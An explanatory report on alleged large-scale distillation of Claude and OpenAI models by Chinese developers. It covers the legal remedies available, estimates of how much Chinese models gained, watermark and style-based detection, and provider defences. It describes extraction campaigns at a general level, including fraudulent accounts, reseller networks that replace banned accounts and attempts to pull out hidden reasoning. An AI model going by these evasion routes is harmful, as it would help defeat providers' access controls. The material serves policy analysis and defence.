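Breach of contract is the easy part of a claim to prove. Both companies' terms in force in 2025 prohibit using their models to build competitors. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models".

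Proving that the Chinese developer agreed to those terms is harder. A developer that buys Claude's answers from a transfer station may have no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic would have to prove that the reseller was acting for the developer, or sue the developer for inducing the reseller to break its own contract. The second claim requires proof that the developer knew about the terms. Companies that kept distilling Claude after Anthropic accused them by name would struggle to deny that they knew.

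Even a clear breach might not be enough, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken the site's terms by copying lyrics. Two years later a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a suit by X against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a similar position to X, since their terms give the customer any rights in the output. They could argue that they object only to customers using a service to build a rival to it, which is an ordinary business restriction, and a court might well agree.

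Collecting the money would also be difficult. Chinese courts can recognise American judgments, as a court in Wuhan first did in 2017, but they often have grounds to refuse. They have less discretion over arbitration awards, because China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, a treaty on enforcing such awards. The treaty still lets a court reject an award that conflicts with its country's public policy, and China's commerce ministry already calls the American terms unfair.

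Alibaba would be the easiest of the accused companies to collect damages from, since its shares trade in New York and it runs data centres in the United States. Foreign companies can be sued in American courts. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery, for example, sued MiniMax in California in September 2025 over its video generator.

### Copyright and the ROSS ruling

A copyright claim needs a protected work and an owner, but Claude's answers are probably not protected by copyright and so have no copyright owner. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that purely machine-made material gets no copyright, and that writing a prompt does not by itself make someone the author of the result. Two months later a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that an author must be human, in a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author.

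OpenAI's terms also assign any rights it has in its models' outputs to the customer. Anthropic's terms do the same, but only if the customer complies with them, so Anthropic could argue that a company distilling Claude received no rights. It would still have to show that the outputs were protected by copyright.

American courts have come closest to the issue in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Ross wanted to build a search engine for court opinions. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, refused to license its material to Ross, so Ross got it through a third party, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. The material included thousands of headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. Ross used them to train its search engine to find opinions that answered a user's question. Thomson Reuters sued in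 2020, and Ross shut down its service a year later, citing the cost of the case.

In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, the trial judge, Bibas (2025), reversed part of his own earlier ruling and rejected Ross's fair use defence. He wrote that Ross had taken the headnotes "to make it easier to develop a competing legal research tool", so it had not transformed them into something with a new purpose. He also counted harm to a market that Thomson Reuters might never have entered. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted that the effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough.

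The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the result on 29 September 2026. It agreed that the headnotes were copyrightable, according to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported that this was the first American appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training. The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

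The facts of the Thomson Reuters case closely resemble the distillation allegations. A company wanted a rival's material to train a competing product, could not buy the right to use it, and went through an intermediary. But the ruling would help Anthropic less, because people did not write Claude's answers and Anthropic does not own them, whereas Thomson Reuters owned headnotes that people had written. The ruling helps with the question of fair use, which a court would reach only after finding that someone owned a copyright.

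The Third Circuit also limited its ruling by stressing that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Thomson Reuters had asked for this in its brief, which is quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) recounts that Bibas had made the same distinction in the trial court.

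The distinction makes sense because Ross's product pointed users to opinions that judges had already written. A generative model writes new text, so its developer can argue that training turned the source material into something new. A distilled language model is also generative, so a Chinese developer could use the same fair-use defence that OpenAI and Anthropic use against authors. If the two companies tried to defeat that defence, they would be arguing against their own best argument.

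The ruling may not last in its present form. Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Authors Alliance, which represents writers who favour broad access to their work, thinks the court was wrong to protect the headnotes. World IP Review's *Why Thomson Reuters v Ross is no 'ordinary copyright case'* suggests that plaintiffs and judges may reuse the ruling's approach to fair use in other disputes.

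### Trade secrets

A company suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 must show that it had valuable information, that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that someone acquired, used or disclosed it wrongfully. The Act counts theft, bribery and misrepresentation as "improper means" of acquiring a secret. It expressly excludes reverse engineering, which is studying a product to find out how it works.

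The accused companies would say that asking a public service questions is reverse engineering, and that someone who buys a cake and works out the recipe has stolen nothing. They would also argue that a company that distils Claude does not even copy its weights, because the student model ends up with different ones.

Anthropic would reply that the companies lied to get access. Trade secret law lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a secret, and a false name on an account looks like a clear example. This is the strongest part of the claim, but Anthropic would have more trouble identifying the secret. Claude's answers can't be secret from the customers who receive them, and those customers generally have no duty to Anthropic to keep them confidential. The hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate, since Anthropic makes an effort to withhold them. But a claim limited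 to those traces would leave out most of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

The most helpful precedent for the American companies is a case brought by Compulife, a small Florida software company that let the public look up life insurance quotes for free on a website. A rival had someone write a program that collected more than 43 million of the quotes in four days. In 2020 a federal appeals court in Atlanta decided that this could be improper even though each quote was public, because collecting so many reproduced much of the secret database behind the website. In 2024 the same court upheld a finding against the rival.

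Distillation likewise involves automated requests on a scale that no ordinary customer would need. But Compulife's quotes came directly from its database, so the rival obtained part of the secret itself. A distilled model behaves like its teacher, which is further from copying. A court would have to decide whether a model's abilities can be a trade secret when its owner sells access to them every day, and it is unclear how it would rule.

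If Anthropic did win, it could seek damages for foreign sales as well as American ones. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that Motorola could recover profits that Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, had made abroad with stolen trade secrets, because some of the wrongdoing took place in the United States.

### False accounts and evaded blocks

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. A company can also sue under it, usually by showing losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

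Breaking a model's terms of use probably does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to search the database, even though he did so for a forbidden purpose. By that reasoning, a customer with a valid account who trains a rival model on the answers has not violated the Act, despite breaking the terms of use.

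The legal position changes once a provider has shut someone out. Power Ventures, which gathered its users' social media accounts in one place, kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook sent it a legal demand to stop and blocked its internet addresses. The federal appeals court for California held in 2016 that this was access without authorisation. Anthropic's situation is quite similar, as it says that new accounts replace banned ones within hours. Just Security suggests that the law on unauthorised access may fit the distillation campaigns better than trade-secret law, because they used fraudulent credentials.

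A defendant could still argue that Anthropic had banned an account in somebody else's name and never told the defendant itself to stop using the service. Anthropic could easily send each accused developer a written demand to stop, which would make that argument much weaker.

Prosecutors could also charge wire fraud, which covers lying over electronic communications to obtain money or property. The accused companies might point out that they paid for many of their subscriptions, but that defence became weaker in 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a contractor who had lied to win bridge-painting work in Philadelphia. The court held that prosecutors need not prove an intention to cause a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers, or the computer time spent on them, count as property.

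Stolen payment cards do not raise this difficulty. Using one is a crime whatever the thief buys with it, and so is using another business's API credentials without permission. It is harder to prove that an AI developer knew how its reseller had obtained access. The United States also has no extradition treaty with China, so a defendant who stayed there could ignore an American indictment. Resellers who operate in or travel to other countries would be at greater risk.

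### Whether export controls can cover an answer

American export controls apply to goods, software and "technology", which the regulations define as information needed to develop, make or use particular items. A worked maths problem or a repaired piece of code usually isn't technology in this sense. The regulations also exclude published information, including material that anyone can get through an unrestricted subscription.

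Anthropic could argue that its service is restricted, since it refuses Chinese customers and limits what other customers may do with Claude's answers. That would remove the exemption for published information, but the answers would still be controlled technology only if they matched a category on the control list. BIS removed the closest category, which covered model weights, in November 2026. Even that category would not have covered distillation, because Claude's weights never leave the computers that run it.

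BIS could try to write a new category for outputs, but officials could not identify a controlled answer by reading it, because customers can use the same solved programming problem either as finished work or as training data. Licensing access by customer would be more practical. A provider might need permission to sell a frontier model's services to any company with a Chinese parent, which would make Anthropic's own policy a rule for all providers. Such a rule would probably face a free-speech challenge, since most outputs are text. In 2000 a federal appeals court held, in a dispute over export controls on encryption, that the First Amendment protects source code.

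### What governments can do without a court

BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List without a trial, so the US government can act without winning any of these arguments. Just Security quotes the test as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests. The account records described by Anthropic and OpenAI would probably meet that test.

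Listing a company has less effect than many people assume. It does not stop an intermediary from renting computers on the company's behalf. The risk-intelligence firm Kharon has documented listed Chinese companies setting up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. BIS wrote a rule extending restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

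Financial sanctions can do more damage. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends considering the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which is aimed at foreigners who steal American trade secrets. But it is unclear whether a model's outputs are trade secrets. Just Security therefore prefers the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows the president to declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, then freeze a company's American property and forbid Americans to deal with the company.

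The 1977 Act also has a gap, because Congress exempted "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The Treasury interprets the exemption as covering only material that already exists when the parties make their deal, which would exclude an answer that Claude has yet to write. An American who wanted to download Kimi after sanctions on Moonshot would have a stronger claim to the exemption, since the file of weights already exists. It is unclear, however, whether weights count as informational material.

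The Pentagon has a separate list of Chinese military companies, known as the Section 1260H list. In December 2025, members of Congress asked it to add DeepSeek. Restrictions on government purchases from listed companies begin in 2026 and 2027. To list a company, the Pentagon must find that it is a Chinese military company, so evidence of distillation is irrelevant.

A procurement ban needs the least legal justification, because a government can usually choose its own suppliers. One such ban, the October order for American civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, may embarrass Chinese developers, but it does not stop them from collecting Claude's answers.

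### Bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want to give the government powers specifically to address distillation. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April. It would direct the government to look for entities in China and Russia that improperly query and copy American models, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Offenders would go on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", and the government could then add them to the Entity List or sanction them, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none, IAPS notes.

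The bill concerns closed models only, and its sanctions overlap with powers the president already has. Its public list of offenders would add political pressure to use them, because the White House would have to explain why it had identified an offender without acting. But the list gives Anthropic no new right to sue. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wanted Congress to go further, and in May 2025 recommended new laws to "criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service", Just Security reports. That would settle much of the legal doubt, but it would let private companies decide, through their terms, what counts as a crime.

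On 5 August, Republican senators Bill Hagerty and Tim Scott and Democratic senators Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Its stated purpose is almost identical to the House bill's, and it went to the Banking Committee the same day. A milder bipartisan bill followed in October. According to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation, and would bring companies together to discuss cyber defence.

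None of these bills had become law going into the last weeks of the session. On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the House bill. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Cases and sanctions so far

No lawsuit or indictment over the campaigns appears to have followed the accusations by early December. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that AI companies defend themselves by detecting suspicious accounts, quietly altering the answers those accounts receive, and sharing intelligence.

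BIS had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Z.AI was already on the list, but for helping the Chinese military. The autumn's sanctions over alleged trade-secret theft may not concern distillation either, since such theft can also involve stolen files or disloyal employees.

The shortage of lawsuits does not prove that the accusations are weak. A trial would be slow, might produce no money, and would let the defendants demand Anthropic's logs and ask how it trained its own models. A loss would be worse, because it could establish that unauthorised distillation is legal.

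### Chinese law

Chinese courts have protected a model from a competitor at least once. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, trained a model that redraws people as comic-book characters. It sued the company behind B612, a photo app with a similar effect, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin in 2025. The judges found that the structure and parameters of B612's model were copied from Douyin's, and treated this as unfair competition.

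That case was about taking the model itself, which distillation does not do, but the court's concern for the money and work Douyin had put into training would still help Anthropic's argument. An amendment to China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law that took effect in October 2025 would also help. It forbids a business to use fraud, or to get around technical protections, to obtain data that a competitor lawfully holds, if doing so harms the competitor and disrupts the market. Using false accounts to evade Anthropic's blocks seems to fit that description closely, though a judge might not accept that an answer Claude writes on request is data that Anthropic already "holds".

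Copyright would be less useful in China, though for a different reason than in the United States. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture and gave it to the user who had written the prompts and adjusted the settings. If judges applied that reasoning to text, a person who carefully questioned Claude might own the copyright in the answers.

Anthropic would also have to explain to a Chinese judge how distillation had harmed it in a market where it refuses to sell. It could more easily show harm by pointing to customers it had lost elsewhere. The amended law allows claims over conduct abroad that disrupts competition in China.

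## How much Chinese models owe to distillation

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. In the same report, two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and called distillation one factor among several.

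The claim about the gap is easier to test because researchers have measured the gap for years. But it can mean either that much of what Chinese models can do came from American models' outputs, or that Chinese models would be much worse today if their developers had never had those outputs. A developer that trained on Claude's answers might have reached the same level with its own data, somewhat later and at greater cost. The first claim would then be true and the second mostly false. The second matters more for policy because it concerns what the United States would gain by stopping distillation.

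### What the Chinese documents show

The best evidence that distillation is widespread is Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government papers. They describe Chinese researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. Chinese companies have since written software to automate this work, and specialist staff prepare the results for training. Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

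The published examples are modest, though. The Shanghai Jiao Tong project used 10,750 training examples from o1 to improve a 72B model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is almost 40 times that size. The Alibaba paper also concerns smaller models, and the Meituan paper of February 2026 still used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as its teacher.

A company secretly breaking Anthropic's terms would be very unlikely to describe doing so in a patent, so the documents probably omit the most important distillation campaigns. Reuters was also looking for distillation, so the 300 documents that mention it can't show what proportion of Chinese AI work depends on it.

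### How much text the campaigns produced

Anthropic gave the number of exchanges in each campaign but not their length. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each exchange in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* For the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February, that gives:

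13 million × 10,000 = 130 billion tokens

13 million × 25,000 = 325 billion tokens

A full training run uses far more. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B took 4.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. The model uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the number of tokens is:

4.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 22 billion) ≈ 36 trillion tokens

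If MiniMax's training run was about as long, the exchanges would come to between 0.4% and 0.9% of it.

This estimate depends on the assumed length of each exchange, which is uncertain. The federal advisory gives a figure of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for all six companies. Taken literally, that suggests about 1,000 tokens per exchange, which would cut MiniMax's total to 13 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the run. But programming sessions can be very long, although much of their text is code that the customer sends and Claude only reads.

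Anthropic's later figures are much bigger. At Lambert's assumed lengths, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 4% to 10% of the Qwen run. That is a lot of text to obtain through false accounts in three months, so the average exchange was probably shorter than Lambert assumed.

### Why a small share can matter

Pre-training accounts for nearly all the tokens in a training run. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, according to Interconnects, so MiniMax's 130 to 325 billion would be 6 to 16 times as much. Text that makes up less than 1% of a training run could therefore supply all the fine-tuning data.

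Fine-tuning also prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen successful attempts. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 tries, and training gives it 16 tries at each problem. The chance of any success is about 0.16%, so there is almost never anything to reinforce. If fine-tuning on a few worked examples raises the success rate to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 16 tries rises to 56%, so there is often something to reinforce.

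Developers call this a cold start. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) describes it as the main use of distilled data. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, and strongly disagrees that Chinese progress depends on such outputs. Reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts, which another model can't supply. The difficult parts are building varied tasks and checking answers in ways the model can't cheat, which each developer has to do for itself.

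Chinese developers may also be using American models for some of the work that Beren thinks they have to do themselves. Anthropic says that distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek allegedly had it grade answers.

Instead of using a cold start, a developer can sample its own model many times, keep the few good answers and train on those, which takes more compute. It can also pay people to write solutions. American developers do this on a large scale through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, and Beren sees no reason why Chinese experts couldn't provide the same service. Beren thinks Chinese developers prefer to use models because models are far cheaper than people.

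DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a developer can skip the cold start. It trained one version by reinforcement learning alone, with no initial reasoning examples. The process worked, though it was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly.

Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. In *How distillation is used today*, he argues that it helps most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. The developer can then collect a first set of answers from the best model and build on them, though even this takes a lot of work.

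In February, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. That was reasonable at the time, but Anthropic has since attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, about 80 times as many.

Dependence probably also varies by company. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers and milder for large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. Anthropic attributes by far the most exchanges to Alibaba, one of the largest of these companies, which doesn't fit the prediction very well. However, a rich company may distil because it is convenient, so heavy use doesn't prove that it has no alternative.

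### What the capability gap shows

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By this measure, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. SCSP gives approximate gaps in points, most of them read off Epoch's chart:

| Date | American lead in ECI points |
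|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |
| After Kimi K3's release in July 2026 | 5 |

The best American score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the January 2025 gap amounted to about two and a half months of progress, and the November 2025 gap to almost eight months.

The timing fits poorly with the claim that distillation is the main reason the gap narrowed. Most of the narrowing happened before February 2025. The federal advisory dates the distillation campaigns from "at least late 2024", and the largest ones Anthropic describes took place in 2026. The gap roughly tripled over about the first year of the alleged campaigns, then shrank again in 2026.

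The claim could still be right in a different form that the chart can't rule out. Chinese developers may have distilled American models in 2023 and 2024 without anyone counting, or American chip controls may have been widening the gap while distillation kept it from growing even more.

More recent measurements also put the best Chinese models a few months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since raised the best score to 368.

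Raschka also gives each model's lag on the day its weights came out. It was 64 days for K3.1 Pro, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model, was 71 days behind in 2024. A developer can evidently follow closely without a secret campaign to distill Claude, at least if it has as many chips as Meta.

The size of the gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The US agency CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and said the gap was widening. However, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that independent measurements show the gap holding steady.

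A larger gap on private tests would be expected if distillation taught Chinese models to do well on familiar benchmarks without giving them the same general ability. It would be equally expected from any developer that trained its models for the public tests, with or without distillation.

Kimi K3's results are uneven in a similar way. People comparing web page designs ranked it above Claude Fable 5 and every other model tested, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But it solved only about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, where some American models solved close to 90%. This pattern is consistent with Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot's earlier campaign targeted coding and tool use, but also with Moonshot having put most of its effort into what its customers buy. Copying Fable 5 can't by itself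 explain how Kimi K3 beat it at web design.

### Other reasons for catching up

The gap would probably have narrowed somewhat even without distillation. A developer in second place knows which ideas have worked and can skip the failures. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the field's most important innovations, including reasoning models, and lists replicating such innovations as one way for developers with less compute to keep up. A developer can replicate a method from a published paper without using Claude's answers.

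Chinese models score high for the compute their developers use. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a sixteenth of its speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5 and scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), five points lower. Distillation would produce this result, because the compute used to train the teacher isn't counted in the student's total. Better algorithms or cleaner data would also produce it.

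Size explains some of Kimi K3's performance. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and is by far the largest open-weight model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If data from Fable 5 had made a dramatic difference, K3 should have scored above the trend. But the trend may already include the effects of years of distillation, so the score is evidence only against a sudden benefit from one new teacher model.

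### Kimi K3 and its successor

The dates also make Fable 5 an unlikely source of much of K3's ability. According to Raschka, Fable 5 was publicly available by about 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 about five weeks later, on 16 July. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact as a teacher, because fine-tuning on a teacher's answers comes at the start of a long process. The federal advisory, however, says Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Moonshot might have had time to add some Fable 5 data late in fine-tuning, but not to build K3 around it.

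Earlier Claude models are more plausible sources, since Anthropic says Moonshot's largest campaign began in May. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another campaign, which tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. It began in the first week of July, at most 15 days before K3's announcement, which was too late to explain much of K3's performance.

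Moonshot denies that K3 is a distilled copy and credits its own architecture, including a new optimiser and a new form of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. These are real achievements, and Moonshot could not have distilled the optimiser from Claude's answers. But a model with an original design can still be trained on another model's answers, so the denial doesn't settle where K3's training data came from.

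Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, provides a rough natural experiment on how much Chinese models depend on distillation. After American companies strengthened their defences, Chinese developers released no new flagship models for about two months, and sceptics concluded that they had relied heavily on distillation. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, calculated that once Moonshot published the weights, the gap between the best open and closed models on its main index would fall from 12 points to 3. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, called this the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

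Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe their progress entirely to distillation. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, for which Moonshot reported using substantially more compute on reinforcement learning. This supports Lambert and Beren, who think that stage produces most of the recent gains. But the base was finished before defences against distillation improved, and Moonshot could have kept using answers it had already collected. The delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 suggests that distillation still matters, since a person familiar with the matter blamed it partly on those defences.

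### Testing a model for its teacher's influence

Chinese models sometimes claim to be Claude. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* presented an early method for measuring distillation, based partly on such contradictions about identity. Lambert explains that a model trained to predict the next token picks up phrases its teacher uses often, including the teacher's name. But the model could also pick up these phrases from the web. DeepSeek gave that explanation for any OpenAI answers in the training data of R1's base model, but it does not cover the later models in Anthropic's complaints.

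A model's writing style may reveal more about distillation. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether leading models could tell which company's model had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified most texts from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, but attributed nearly every text from Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, to Claude. Since it could recognise the older models, K3 probably writes much more like Claude than they do.

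Fable 5.2 also attributed nearly all texts from Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B to GPT. But it recognised few texts from any GLM model, so there is no earlier style to compare with GLM-5.3's. Thairath reported that a separate 90-question test also found Kimi K3 notably similar to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but found no such similarity for DeepSeek's model.

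These results are strong evidence that K3 owes something to Claude, but they don't show how much. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that a student model could learn ChatGPT's style without learning its knowledge. The pattern also appears outside China. Fable 5.2 attributed most texts from xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT.

The error rate of such comparisons is also difficult to measure. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that methods based on similar outputs are not always reliable. To test them, researchers need models that they know never learned from the teacher, and those are becoming scarce. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), which tries to pick a model's teacher from ten candidates, notes that most leading models may already have learned from one another. Its controlled experiments therefore relied mainly on pairs of models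 from different American companies, whose terms limit distillation between them.

Researchers can control errors much better when they can mark the teacher model in advance. The teacher's developer makes it use certain words slightly more often, in a secret pattern called a watermark, and a student model trained on enough of its text picks up the same pattern. The developer then prompts the suspect model and calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the model had never trained on the marked text. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses p-values in this way to limit false accusations.

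In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), an 8B Llama model picked up a watermark after training on 40,000 texts from a watermarked teacher model. The test was meant to wrongly flag 1% of models not trained on watermarked text, but the actual rate for students of an unwatermarked teacher was slightly higher. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports false-positive rates that match the chosen threshold. Even an accurate test needs a strict threshold, because a company that tested 40 models not trained on watermarked text at a 5% threshold would expect to wrongly flag two of them.

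*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) shows why detecting distillation is easier than measuring it. The researchers marked a teacher's answers to school maths problems and mixed them with unrelated material in a training set of 1,000 examples. They then asked each student 100 maths questions, and counted it as distilled if at least 22 answers carried the mark:

| Marked maths answers in the training set | Student's answers carrying the mark |
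|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 100 |
| 5% | 57 of 100 |
| 20% | 82 of 100 |
| 80% | 93 of 100 |

None of the students' answers to 100 unrelated questions carried the mark, so the test produced no false positives there. But it could detect a student trained on just 50 marked examples, and raising the marked share from 20% to 80% added only 11 marked answers. A positive result is therefore a poor guide to how much marked text a developer used, and it doesn't show how much that text helped.

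### What would settle the question

Any of the accused developers could measure how much distillation helped one of its own models. It would take two copies of the model from before fine-tuning and train the first with the full recipe, including the answers from American models. For the second, it would replace those answers with the best substitutes it could get for the same money, such as solutions by Chinese experts or its own model's successful attempts. It would then give both copies the same amount of reinforcement learning and compare them on private tests. Moonshot is well placed to do this because it has already trained two models from K3's base.

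At 14 ECI points a year, a seven-point difference between the copies would mean that distillation had saved the developer about six months, and a one-point difference would mean less than a month. The developer would have to repeat the runs to rule out luck. The comparison would also miss any benefit from American outputs used in pre-training, because both copies would share it.

Even a perfect experiment might not produce a single percentage for distillation's contribution. Suppose that training on American models' answers alone raises a model's score by 4 points, reinforcement learning alone raises it by 6, and the two together raise it by 16, because the answers give reinforcement learning something to build on. Distillation's contribution is then 10 points if measured by removing the answers, but only 4 if measured by adding them first. For policy, the better measure is how much the model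 loses when its developer has to do without the answers.

Fully disclosing the training data would be cheaper than running the experiment. The developer would list its sources and the number of tokens from each, and an independent auditor would compare the list with the American companies' logs. This would establish how much of the American models' text the developer used, but not how much it benefited. Accused companies are unlikely to volunteer this information, since it could be used as evidence for sanctions or in a lawsuit. Anthropic could start by publishing how many tokens each campaign involved and how many of those Claude generated.

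## Whether unauthorised distillation can be prevented

Legal action starts after a distiller has collected a model's answers, so American AI companies are also trying to stop distillers from getting the answers, or to make them less useful for training. If this works, companies can manage unauthorised distillation as a security problem, much as banks manage card fraud. If it doesn't, a company with a frontier model has to choose between selling it widely and keeping its lead.

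### Checking who the customer is

The simplest defence is to deny distillers access. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies and has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which were the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. It can also demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that don't provide it.

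Intermediaries weaken this defence and all the others. An identity check can show who opened an account but not who receives the answers. Anthropic says one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A developer that buys saved conversations from a reseller never deals with the provider.

### Spotting a campaign

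Detection works better on batches of requests than on single requests, which can look harmless on their own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a batch with ordinary past traffic, so nobody has to label individual requests as hostile.

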